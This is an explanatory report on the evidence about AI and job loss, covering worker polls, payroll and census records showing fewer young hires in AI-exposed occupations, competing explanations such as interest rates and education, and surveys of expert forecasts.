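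Hartley and colleagues asked respondents about their own jobs, while Anthropic offered job loss as one harm that AI might do and counted every answer above the lowest point on a five-point scale as worry. A cook who has never used AI may think her own job is safe but worry about what AI will do to her children's prospects. A programmer who uses AI all day may think she has a one-in-four chance of losing her job but still expect AI to be good for the country. The cook would appear more worried in Anthropic's poll, and the programmer would appear more worried in Hartley and colleagues' survey.

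People's answers depend heavily on whose jobs the question asks about, even within one poll. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Pew Research Center (2026) got a similar answer to the general question, with 71% expecting fewer American jobs over the next 20 years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), about half feared that AI could put someone they live with out of work.

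These figures show that wording changes how many people worry. To explain the disagreement, it also has to change whether users or non-users worry more. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a test, because it gives answers to both kinds of question by how much people had used AI in the past month, at work or elsewhere:

| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
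|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effect on jobs to be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect it to be very negative | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Worried about losing own job or hours | 26% | 27% | 31% |
| Not working | 43% | 29% | 26% |
| Worried, as a share of those with a job | 46% | 38% | 42% |

The second and third rows show the same contradiction, with heavy users less gloomy than non-users about jobs in general but more worried about their own. However, 43% of the non-users had no job, and the third row counts them as not worried. The last row includes only people with jobs, and there heavy users are no more worried than non-users. Only about 110 of the non-users had jobs, so the four-point difference could easily be chance.

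Annenberg's figures therefore support half of the explanation, that non-users are gloomier about jobs in general. Evidence for the other half, that users fear more for their own jobs, comes from *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, in which Makridis used four waves of Gallup's panel of employed adults between 2023 and early 2026. In most waves, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to say that their job was very likely to disappear within five years. Only 3% to 4% of all workers said so. The link was much weaker among people who felt respected at work, which suggests that fear depends on the employer as well as on what people have seen AI do.

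Differences in who answered explain less of the gap. Anthropic's non-users include pensioners and students, while everyone who uses AI at work has a job. But in Annenberg's data, older people use AI less and are less pessimistic about its effect on jobs, so including pensioners probably narrowed Anthropic's gap. Attitude seems more important. In Anthropic's poll, 46% of daily users at work worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, against 62% of people who never use it there. The gap on job loss, a very different subject, was also 16 points, so daily users seem to be calmer about AI altogether. Anthropic says that the low worry among its heaviest users probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

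Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if people believe that using AI makes them less afraid of it. This interest probably did not distort the figures. Annenberg, which does not sell AI, found a similar gap in its "very negative" answers, and Anthropic also published the unwelcome result that job loss was the most common fear in every state. The interest is easier to see in Anthropic's explanations for the gap, the first of which is that experience helps people build skills and makes job loss seem less threatening. Emergent Ventures and the Archbridge Institute, neither of which sells AI, helped fund Hartley and colleagues' surveys.

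### The optimists who hand over the most

Wording can't explain the results of Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, because Anthropic asked them about their own work. People who hand more whole tasks to Claude are more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, their job security and their chances of finding a new job over the next year. They also say that AI can do a larger share of their work. Hartley and colleagues would expect them to learn this about AI's abilities, but to draw the opposite conclusion about their own prospects.

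Some of this pattern probably comes from who was in the sample. Computing workers made up 30% of it, against 4% of American jobs, and anyone who had already lost a job and closed their account would be missing. Enthusiasts may also be the people most willing to hand over whole tasks. Anthropic can't rule this out, though the pattern hardly changed when the company controlled for how long each person had used Claude, a rough measure of enthusiasm. People who own a business or run a team may hand over the most, and they benefit from saved hours that would threaten an employee's job.

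A person can also expect both a pay rise and a risk of dismissal. Ten percent of the respondents thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and 38% of those gave AI as the reason, so about 4% of the whole sample expected to lose their job to AI. Even these respondents, who are among AI's keenest users, worried more about other people's jobs than their own. Over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%.

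Anthropic's commercial interest can't easily explain this optimism, because the company has also reported that customers with the largest speed-ups worry more about displacement. Speed and delegation may affect workers' outlooks differently. A faster worker may wonder how many of her colleagues the firm still needs, while someone who delegates whole projects may feel like a manager.

### What a survey of employed people can't count

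All these surveys ask what people expect, but Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* reports job losses that have already happened. In the summer of 2026, YouGov asked 1,250 employed American adults whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, 95% said no, and the rest were not sure. That is less than 1% a year over three and a half years, whereas the 20% that workers expect over two years is 10% a year.

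Dixon, a sociologist, notes that the survey included no jobless people, so it missed anyone still looking for work after losing a job to AI. A rough correction can use the official unemployment rate, which was 4.1% when the survey began. Of every 1,000 people in the labour force, 959 had a job and 41 did not. If 3% of the 959 had lost a job to AI, the total would be about 29 plus however many of the 41 had too.

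Two polls of people who had lost jobs suggest possible estimates of the share of job losses involving AI. In Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*, 13% of people who had lost a job in the year to summer 2025 thought AI had played a role. In Resume Genius' *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026), 22% of 1,000 laid-off workers said their employer had told them automation replaced their role, and another 31% suspected that AI had contributed, for a total of 53%.

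| Share of the unemployed who lost a job to AI | Unemployed people affected | Everyone affected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29 |
| 13% | 5 | 34 |
| 22% | 9 | 38 |
| 53% | 22 | 51 |
| All | 41 | 70 |

Some unemployed people resigned or are looking for their first job, so the lower rows are more realistic than the higher ones. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If there were 20 of them for every 1,000 people in the labour force and half had lost a job to AI, the total would be about 6% even with the 53% row. Counting the missing people could therefore raise Dixon's figure from 3% to 4% or 5%, and perhaps double it, but it can't bring the figure close to the losses that workers expect.

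The correction matters more for a forecast of lasting job loss, because all 29 people in the first row have found work again. Dixon's survey leaves out everyone who has not, and they are the people whose job loss would show up in the employment figures.

The 3% may also be too high. It represents about 38 people, so a few careless answers would make a large difference. If two in every hundred respondents ticked "yes" by mistake, two-thirds of the reported losses would be errors. In another of Dixon's results, about 6% said they had landed a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for AI systems. In a workforce of 150 million that would be nine million people, which seems far too many. Some respondents probably read that question loosely, and they may have read the question about job loss the same way.

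### Whether workers can know that AI was the cause

In polls of people who have lost their jobs, the share who link the loss to AI ranges from 1% to 53%. James and Pendell asked people still out of work after a layoff to describe the main reason in their own words, and 1% named AI or automation. Verasight asked directly whether AI had played any role, and Resume Genius counted unconfirmed suspicions as well.

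The results differ partly because the polls asked different questions. A woman whose employer blamed a reorganisation would write "reorganisation" in Gallup's box, but might tick "suspect" in Resume Genius's list. The samples also differ. Verasight's 13% comes from 139 people, with a margin of error of about ten points, and covers an earlier year. Resume Genius, which sells software for writing CVs, used a quick online poll and found that laid-off technology workers were the most likely to blame AI, at 75%. None of these polls checked the answers against what employers decided.

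Employers' explanations can understate or overstate AI's role in layoffs. James and Pendell point out that answers such as restructuring or cost-cutting may hide AI's influence on the decision. But a firm that hired too many people may prefer to say that it is modernising. *The Majority of Employees See 'AI Layoffs' As an Excuse* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of surveyed workers thought employers often use AI as an excuse for cutting costs. Even the 22% in Resume Genius's poll who heard about automation from their employer may have been misled.

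Workers are often too far from the decision to know whether AI caused their job loss. The Reuters/Ipsos report includes Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey who lost her work writing letters to government officials and suspects that AI had something to do with it. A client can stop sending work without giving a reason. A translator whose agency closes may blame bad management when the agency's largest customer had switched to AI, or blame AI when that customer had gone bankrupt.

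People who miss out on a job because of AI are the least likely to know it. When a firm adopts AI and hires fewer juniors, as in Raymond and Dillon's study, a graduate it would otherwise have hired is never dismissed, so she can truthfully answer "no" when a pollster asks whether she has lost a job to AI.

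## Young workers in employment records

An employer can cut jobs with AI without dismissing anyone. For example, an accounting office with 40 staff, eight of them under 26, might hire four graduates each September to replace people who leave. If AI saves the office about two people's work one year, the partners can hire two graduates instead of four. The 38 people who then work there can truthfully say that AI helps them and that nobody has lost a job to it. Total staff has fallen by 5%, but the number under 26 has fallen by a quarter.

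The senior staff may save time because AI does work they used to give to juniors, such as matching invoices to payments or drafting a letter, and they no longer have to explain the task, wait for the result and correct it. A manager can therefore be right to be enthusiastic about AI while openings for beginners close. The early-career mathematicians who expected fewer posts feared this kind of loss, but nobody had counted the posts.

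Workplace surveys can't reach people who were never hired. Employment records don't identify them either, but researchers can use the records to count how many people of each age hold each kind of job. These counts can show that young people are missing, but it is harder to find out why.

### A 19% gap in payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of these firms. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Their August 2026 revision covers January 2021 to June 2026.

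Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have about 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They have about 89, which is 19% fewer. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15%.

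Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, a large fall in their employment hardly changes the total.

Firms hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing them faster. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base salaries and starting pay barely changed with exposure, so a graduate who did get a job would see nothing unusual in her pay.

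Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Claude's logs to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation in how much people handed tasks over. The link was weaker for older workers, and working alongside AI was not associated with a similar decline. They suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience. Claude's logs overrepresent programmers, but the gap for the youngest workers also appears with five other exposure measures and when technology firms are excluded.

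The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients. The sample contains few very small firms, and a larger share of its workers are in exposed occupations than in the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the ADP data with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. At ADP's clients, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. In the survey, the difference was 2 points, which could be due to chance.

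The payroll data and the survey give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Changes to the survey's population weights in 2024 may explain some of the difference, since an unweighted count of respondents gives an overall gap of about 5 points. Young people may also be finding work at new, small firms that the payroll sample doesn't cover. The 19% figure is therefore better evidence about office work than about young workers in general.

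### Fewer hires in government and company records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reaches a similar result using official records that match employers with their workers, rather than data from one payroll company. It compares industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12.4% relative to less exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. An immediate drop in hiring of young people accounts for most of that decline.

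By early 2025 the hiring rate in these industries had largely recovered, but only because hires were being divided by a smaller number of workers. A firm with 50 young employees that hires ten a year has a hiring rate of 20%. If it shrinks to 40 and hires eight, the rate is still 20%, so a forecaster who looked only at the rate would miss the two lost openings a year.

Atkinson and Yamco (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found the same pattern from the worker's side in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them went directly from outside the workforce into a job, and layoffs contributed little.

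Industries and occupations can differ in many ways besides their use of AI, so it helps to compare firms that adopted it with firms that did not. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 3.7% of the firms had done so by March 2025, but these firms were large and employed about 16% of the workers.

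From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at other firms, while senior employment kept to its earlier trend. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm gives nearly the same figure, so a general slump at the adopting firms can't explain the drop. Adopters hired fewer juniors, and the juniors they already had became less likely to leave. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' ads for junior jobs.

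The fall was largest for juniors from moderately prestigious universities and smaller for those from the most and least prestigious ones. A professor at a leading university who judges the job market by her own students would therefore see a smaller fall.

Hosseini and Lichtinger couldn't identify firms whose staff use AI but that hadn't advertised jobs involving it. Counting those firms as non-adopters probably makes the measured effect too small. However, the national loss could be smaller than the 9% suggests. For example, if adopters hire 900 fewer juniors and other firms hire those same 900 people, the gap between the two groups of firms grows, but none of those people is out of work.

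The speed of the decline is also puzzling, because it began in early 2023, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. If so, p, the share of saved hours that employers turn into fewer jobs, could exceed one for a while. If the expectations proved wrong, firms would start hiring juniors again and p could fall back.

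### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. When borrowing costs more, firms tend to expand less and hire fewer beginners. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, and that the rise in interest rates fits this timing better than ChatGPT's release does.

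The available tests suggest interest rates explain a minor part of the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to rates than others, because the most sensitive ones include construction. Adjusting for this left their estimate almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. Their sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy, which would leave about 9 of the 12.4 points.

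A general slowdown in hiring may also hurt young workers more. A warehouse that hires many people at 18 already employs them by 22, so a hiring freeze has little effect on its number of 22- to 25-year-olds. An insurer that hires graduates at 22 would lose much of that age group in a freeze of the same length. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree, where this explanation is weaker.

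Young workers' employment grew an estimated 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Education is the one factor that greatly reduces this gap. The share of graduates in an occupation is closely tied to its exposure, and none of the least exposed occupations has a graduate share above 35%. Adjusting for the share of graduates cuts the gap to 9 points. In a sample of firms that starts later, the same adjustment cuts it from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance.

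The right figure depends on why graduates' employment has weakened. If the pandemic damaged students' education and employers now find graduates less able, the adjustment rightly removes that effect. If AI is replacing what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause. But AI also threatens work done by people without degrees, which weakens this argument. Customer service, one of the most exposed occupations, employs many of them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed are shrinking while the least exposed are growing.

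Remote work is harder to separate from AI, because many of the same jobs suit both. Employers may avoid hiring beginners if nobody can train them in person. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work only cuts the 18-point gap to about 15, but researchers who used online professional profiles and job advertisements found that remote work accounts for much of the link with AI. The two sources measure seniority differently, one by age and the other by job title, which may explain some of the disagreement.

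The pandemic also distorts the starting point. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points in 2020 relative to the least exposed, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall had reversed the pandemic rise by late 2022, and a return to normal would have stopped there. The decline continued for another three and a half years, which supports a lasting cause but doesn't show that the cause is AI.

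### The same gap in earlier recessions

Young workers also lost ground in these industries before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used official employment records for 21 states to compare the recent period with the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths. They applied today's exposure scores to all three periods. The table gives the change in employment over each period for ages 22 to 24 and 35 to 44. The last row shows how much young workers' employment fell in exposed industries relative to other industries, minus the same figure for older workers.

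| | 2001 recession | 2008–09 recession | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative fall for the young | 15% | 18% | 16% |

A 16% fall among young workers does not prove that AI had an effect, since ordinary recessions produced falls of the same size. But older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both recessions and have not done so recently, and most other groups have gained jobs. Meng and Chen also looked at 30 periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–09 recession, and the recent fall was larger than the change in nearly all of them.

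The gap could still be due to chance. When Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure scores among all industries, a gap this large appeared about twice in a thousand tries, but when they shuffled scores only within broad sectors, it appeared 12% of the time. Exposed industries cluster in a few sectors, so a problem specific to those sectors could look like an effect of AI.

### The class of 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to examine the first summer in which they thought AI use was widespread enough to affect new graduates. They compared unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers because many graduates enter the job market in those months, and the unemployment rate is always nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest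 of the year.

The official unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work. Fairlie and Wu added graduates who want a job but aren't searching, a group that includes some of the people whom nobody hired. This made the rate nearly two percentage points higher. Even so, they found no significant rise in the broader rate in summer 2026, either compared with the previous four years or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees.

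Meng and Chen report that 72.0% of all 22- to 25-year-olds had a job between July 2025 and September 2026, against 72.3% in the months before ChatGPT. This is compatible with a 19% gap in exposed jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and works in a café still counts as employed. In the same survey, the number working in exposed occupations barely changed while the number in other occupations grew by 8%. Young people seem to be entering different jobs more than failing to find any, although a worse first job can lower someone's pay for years.

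Meng and Chen's measure of the gap, which also compares the young with workers aged 30 to 49, is about 12% for those months. Before July 2025 it was only 2%, but the survey was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 11%. The 12% also depends on the method. It shrinks to 2%, and could be due to chance, when they weight every combination of occupation, state and month equally, regardless of how many people it contains.

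In France, the change again shows in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI*, published by the country's central bank in October, that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

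People who stay in their jobs leave fewer vacancies for newcomers. IESE Business School's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025, updated October 2026) describes falling job mobility in the most exposed industries, along with falling wages, especially among junior employees. The wage result conflicts with the steady base pay in the ADP records. Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and commission, so some of the lost wages may have come from those.

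### What a finding of no effect can exclude

Studies that group all workers together often find no decline in exposed occupations. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, a Brookings article by researchers who worked on a report from the Budget Lab at Yale University, describes a broadly stable mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Hartley and colleagues found no clear fall in job advertisements with their main measure, and the Danish records showed no effect on pay or hours.

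A few results are positive. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites work by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, who found that sectors more exposed to AI gained employment up to 2024. This doesn't contradict the findings on young workers, because a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners. Matthew Baird and colleagues found that firms adopting GitHub's Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers, which directly contradicts Raymond and Dillon's finding of about 40% fewer junior hires. Growing firms may buy Copilot while they are recruiting anyway, a problem Raymond and Dillon tried to avoid by using contract dates.

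When a study finds no effect, the width of its confidence interval matters more than its point estimate. In their paper on null results, Meng and Chen calculate how large the effect would be if all the time that workers say they save became lost employment, which corresponds to p = 1. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend with AI, so the paper's benchmark is 0.36 per unit of AI time. Under this assumption, an occupation that spent 10% of its hours with AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs.

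They then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison between occupations with high and low exposure, which produced the interval given earlier, from a relative fall in employment of about 5% to a rise of nearly 8%. If hours with AI rise in proportion to exposure, a p of one would have produced a relative fall of about 4.6%, just inside the interval. The largest response that fits the interval is 0.39, slightly above 0.36. In terms of p, the interval runs from about −1.6, which would mean AI leads employers to hire, to about 1.1.

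The margin is so thin that the method of calculation can change the result. One version of the test, which removes the 2015 to 2019 trend, seemed to rule out a p of one until Meng and Chen raised the number of random resamples from 499 to nearly two million. The upper limit was then 0.38, and the test no longer ruled out a p of one. A second comparison, with a different exposure score and data to early 2025, gives an upper limit of 0.45, above the benchmark of 0.35. A third covers 686 occupations, and its standard error would have to shrink by more than half to rule out a p of one.

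These limits could also be too strict, because they rest on the assumption that an occupation with twice the exposure spends twice as many hours with AI. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, hours rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as assumed, though the estimate is imprecise. If the same held for individual occupations, the exposed group would have used little more AI than the other group. A p of one would then have produced a gap of only about 1%, which no study of this size could detect.

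A finding of no effect does rule out mass displacement so far, at least if job losses track exposure to AI. At mid-2026 levels of use, a p of one means about 22 lost jobs per thousand. If AI had eliminated 100 per thousand, in the same proportions across occupations, the exposed group would have fallen behind by more than 20%, which is far outside the interval.

The same finding barely constrains p, the rate at which employers convert saved hours into job cuts, and that rate matters more as AI use grows. If Americans came to spend 30% of their work hours with AI and still saved 0.36 hours for each of those hours, a p of one would remove about 16 million jobs from a workforce of 150 million, while a p of zero would remove none. Today's employment figures are consistent with both values. They would narrow the range if use grew and the gap did not. If hours of use tripled and the interval stayed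 the same, p could be no higher than about 0.4.

A steady total can also hide large losses in particular occupations. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in 18 exposed occupations, which have about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8%. If these occupations had matched overall growth, they would have had only about 100,000 more jobs. But customer service representatives and some kinds of secretary lost far more than the average, and growth among medical secretaries offset part of the losses.

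Meng and Chen do not put the results for young workers on their scale, because they can't match the occupations and weights. As a rough, invented example, suppose workers in exposed occupations spend 10% of their hours using AI, so that a p of one would mean 3.6 fewer jobs in every 100. If workers aged 22 to 25 would normally hold eight of those 100 jobs, a 19% shortfall among them is about 1.5 jobs. That makes p about 0.4 if AI caused the whole shortfall, and about 0.2 if education, interest rates and other causes account for half of it. An occupation can therefore have about a fifth fewer young workers than expected while its total employment falls by less than the reported time savings would allow.

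The shortfall may grow as these workers age. People who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared were 26 to 29 by late 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues already find a smaller gap, about 7 percentage points, among workers aged 26 to 30 at firms they have followed since 2021. At the smaller set of firms with records back to 2018, the gap for this age group is about 5 points and could be due to chance.

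## Expert forecasts of job loss: who is asked and who answers

Employment records stop at the present, so a figure for 2030 or 2050 has to come from someone's judgement, and forecasters often ask experts. The result of an expert survey depends on whom the researchers invite, who replies, and how the researchers word the questions and combine the answers.

### Seventy years between two wordings

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace, who leads them, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that they had run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and that the 2024 results were coming soon. The newest edition with a published paper, from October 2023, collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

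The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. An occupation counted as fully automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. The two dates should therefore be close, but they are about 70 years apart.

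The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date, the 774 people who answered the occupation question had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a judge or a nursery teacher will probably name a later date than someone thinking about tasks in the abstract. Nobody knows which wording produces the better forecast, so quoting only 2047 or only 2116 favors one conclusion without evidence that it is more accurate.

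The date for occupations has also moved a great deal between editions, although AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 answers, put the 50% mark at 2138. The 2022 edition put it at 2164, and the 2023 edition at 2116. The 10% mark has been much steadier, at 2036 in the 2016 edition and 2037 in the 2023 edition.

AI Impacts contributes to this instability by averaging the researchers' probabilities for each year. If four of ten researchers think full automation is practically impossible this century, the average can reach 50% only once the other six average about 83%, so a minority can push the date back by decades. Taking the median of the researchers' own 50% dates would give those four much less influence.

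The instructions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so these dates are forecasts of how much work AI could do, not of job loss. They contain almost no information about p, which depends on what employers do with the saved hours.

### Who was on the list

In 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, or about 21%. For the 2023 edition of the survey, Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others and found that most responded at similar rates. This reduces concern about bias from traits such as seniority, but neither the check nor reweighting can account for traits that nobody recorded.

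Forecasts also depend on where researchers recruit their experts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and expected this to reach 60% within ten years. The conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. Those at a meeting devoted to human-level AI expected faster progress and were more certain about it. Although all the respondents were AI specialists, recruiting at only one of the conferences would have produced a different "expert view".

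Experts may also judge their own work differently from other people's. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027, work in retail by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053, and they put their own occupation last of the four. They may have been right that research is harder to automate, but they also knew the awkward parts of their own job better than those of a truck driver's. Progress since then hasn't followed their order very closely. AI agents now do a large share of the coding at Anthropic, and most trucks still have drivers.

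Surveys that include non-experts have selection problems in both the expert and public samples. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) asked 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and members of the public which occupations were at risk. The experts were more cautious than the public about how many jobs machines would take. However, the public sample was recruited through an invitation at the end of a news article about an AI beating top poker players. Having just read that article, these respondents probably rated AI more highly than the average person did.

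Pew Research Center (2025) had a better sample of the public, drawn from its standing panel of American adults. It also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences where they were authors or presenters. Over the next 20 years, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. But the experts were more pessimistic about some occupations. For example, 62% of them expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Knowing more about self-driving vehicles can make someone more pessimistic about truck drivers' jobs without making them pessimistic about employment as a whole.

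### Four groups and one questionnaire

Pew's question about jobs has no numbers, so one person who ticks "fewer" may mean a loss of 1% and another a loss of 40%. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for figures. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they put the same questions to economists, AI specialists, the American public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the survey.

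The team invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished. Of these, 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers met the team's criteria. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the team paid experts $100 an hour, which is more attractive to a junior lecturer than to a famous professor. Well-known economists, including every living Nobel laureate in the subject, made up 11% of the economists on the invitation list but only two of the 69 who took part. The participants were also younger than the economists on the list, and 35% of them worked in North America, compared with 55% of the list.

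Karger and colleagues therefore gave more weight to experienced and North American economists. They describe the effect as minimal overall, but it was moderate to large for long-run employment forecasts, which became more extreme. Those forecasts evidently depend on which economists reply. The samples of AI specialists were too small to reweight, so their answers represent only the respondents.

The main measure was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. Respondents gave their best guess for 2030 and 2050, and then their guess for 2050 if AI progress is "rapid", meaning that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median answers:

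| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation in 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Participation in 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050 after rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Annual economic growth, 2045–2049, after rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Much of the expected fall comes from an ageing population, not AI. Economists expected 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress is slow. That is 4.2 percentage points above 55.0%, a difference of about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to ten million. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

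The economists also expected little unemployment, forecasting 5% in 2030, or 6% if progress is rapid. Anthropic's staff forecast more than 12% for the same year. The two groups had different professions and employers and answered different questionnaires, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

The public was more pessimistic about jobs than the experts in Pew's survey, but more optimistic than the economists in Karger and colleagues' study. The form of the question may explain the difference. Karger and colleagues showed respondents a chart of past participation rates, which have moved slowly for decades. Even someone who believes that AI will destroy jobs may predict a small change after seeing such a chart. They acknowledge that their forecasters may have stuck too closely to the historical data.

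The economists' answers also imply a rough value for p. They expect Americans to spend 24.2% of their work hours using generative AI in 2030 if progress is rapid, and 8.0% if it is slow. Workers now report saving about 0.36 hours per hour of AI use, so at that rate the extra use would save 5.8% of all work hours. The economists' forecasts of participation and unemployment together imply that employment would be about 4.6% lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Dividing 4.6 by 5.8 gives a p of about 0.8. If better AI saved twice as much time per hour of use, p would be about 0.4.

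This calculation combines medians from separate questions, so perhaps no single economist holds all of these views. Still, it suggests that economists forecast modest job losses because they expect people to use AI for only a quarter of their working hours even after it outperforms them on most tasks, not because they expect employers to keep everyone on. In their written explanations, economists most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to spread.

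### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

People who expect very different numbers of jobs might disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about how employers and customers will use it. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses this distinction to sort the best-known commentators. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both expect AI to do many tasks reliably within five to ten years, but only Amodei doubts that enough new jobs will appear. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to take longer to reach that point.

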